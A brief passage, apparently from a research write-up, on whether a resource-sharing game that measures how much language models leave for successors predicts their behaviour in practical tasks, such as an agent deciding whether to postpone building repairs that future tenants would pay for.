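A large difference in final stocks would therefore support cautious predictions about similar games with similar instructions. To test whether it predicts more than that, researchers could give the same models practical tasks in which the outsiders are less obvious. For example, an agent managing a building for its current tenants might have to decide whether to postpone repairs that the next tenants would pay for. If the models that leave more for successors in the game also postpone fewer repairs than other models, but only when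 the next tenants would pay, the game would be measuring a tendency that also affects practical decisions.
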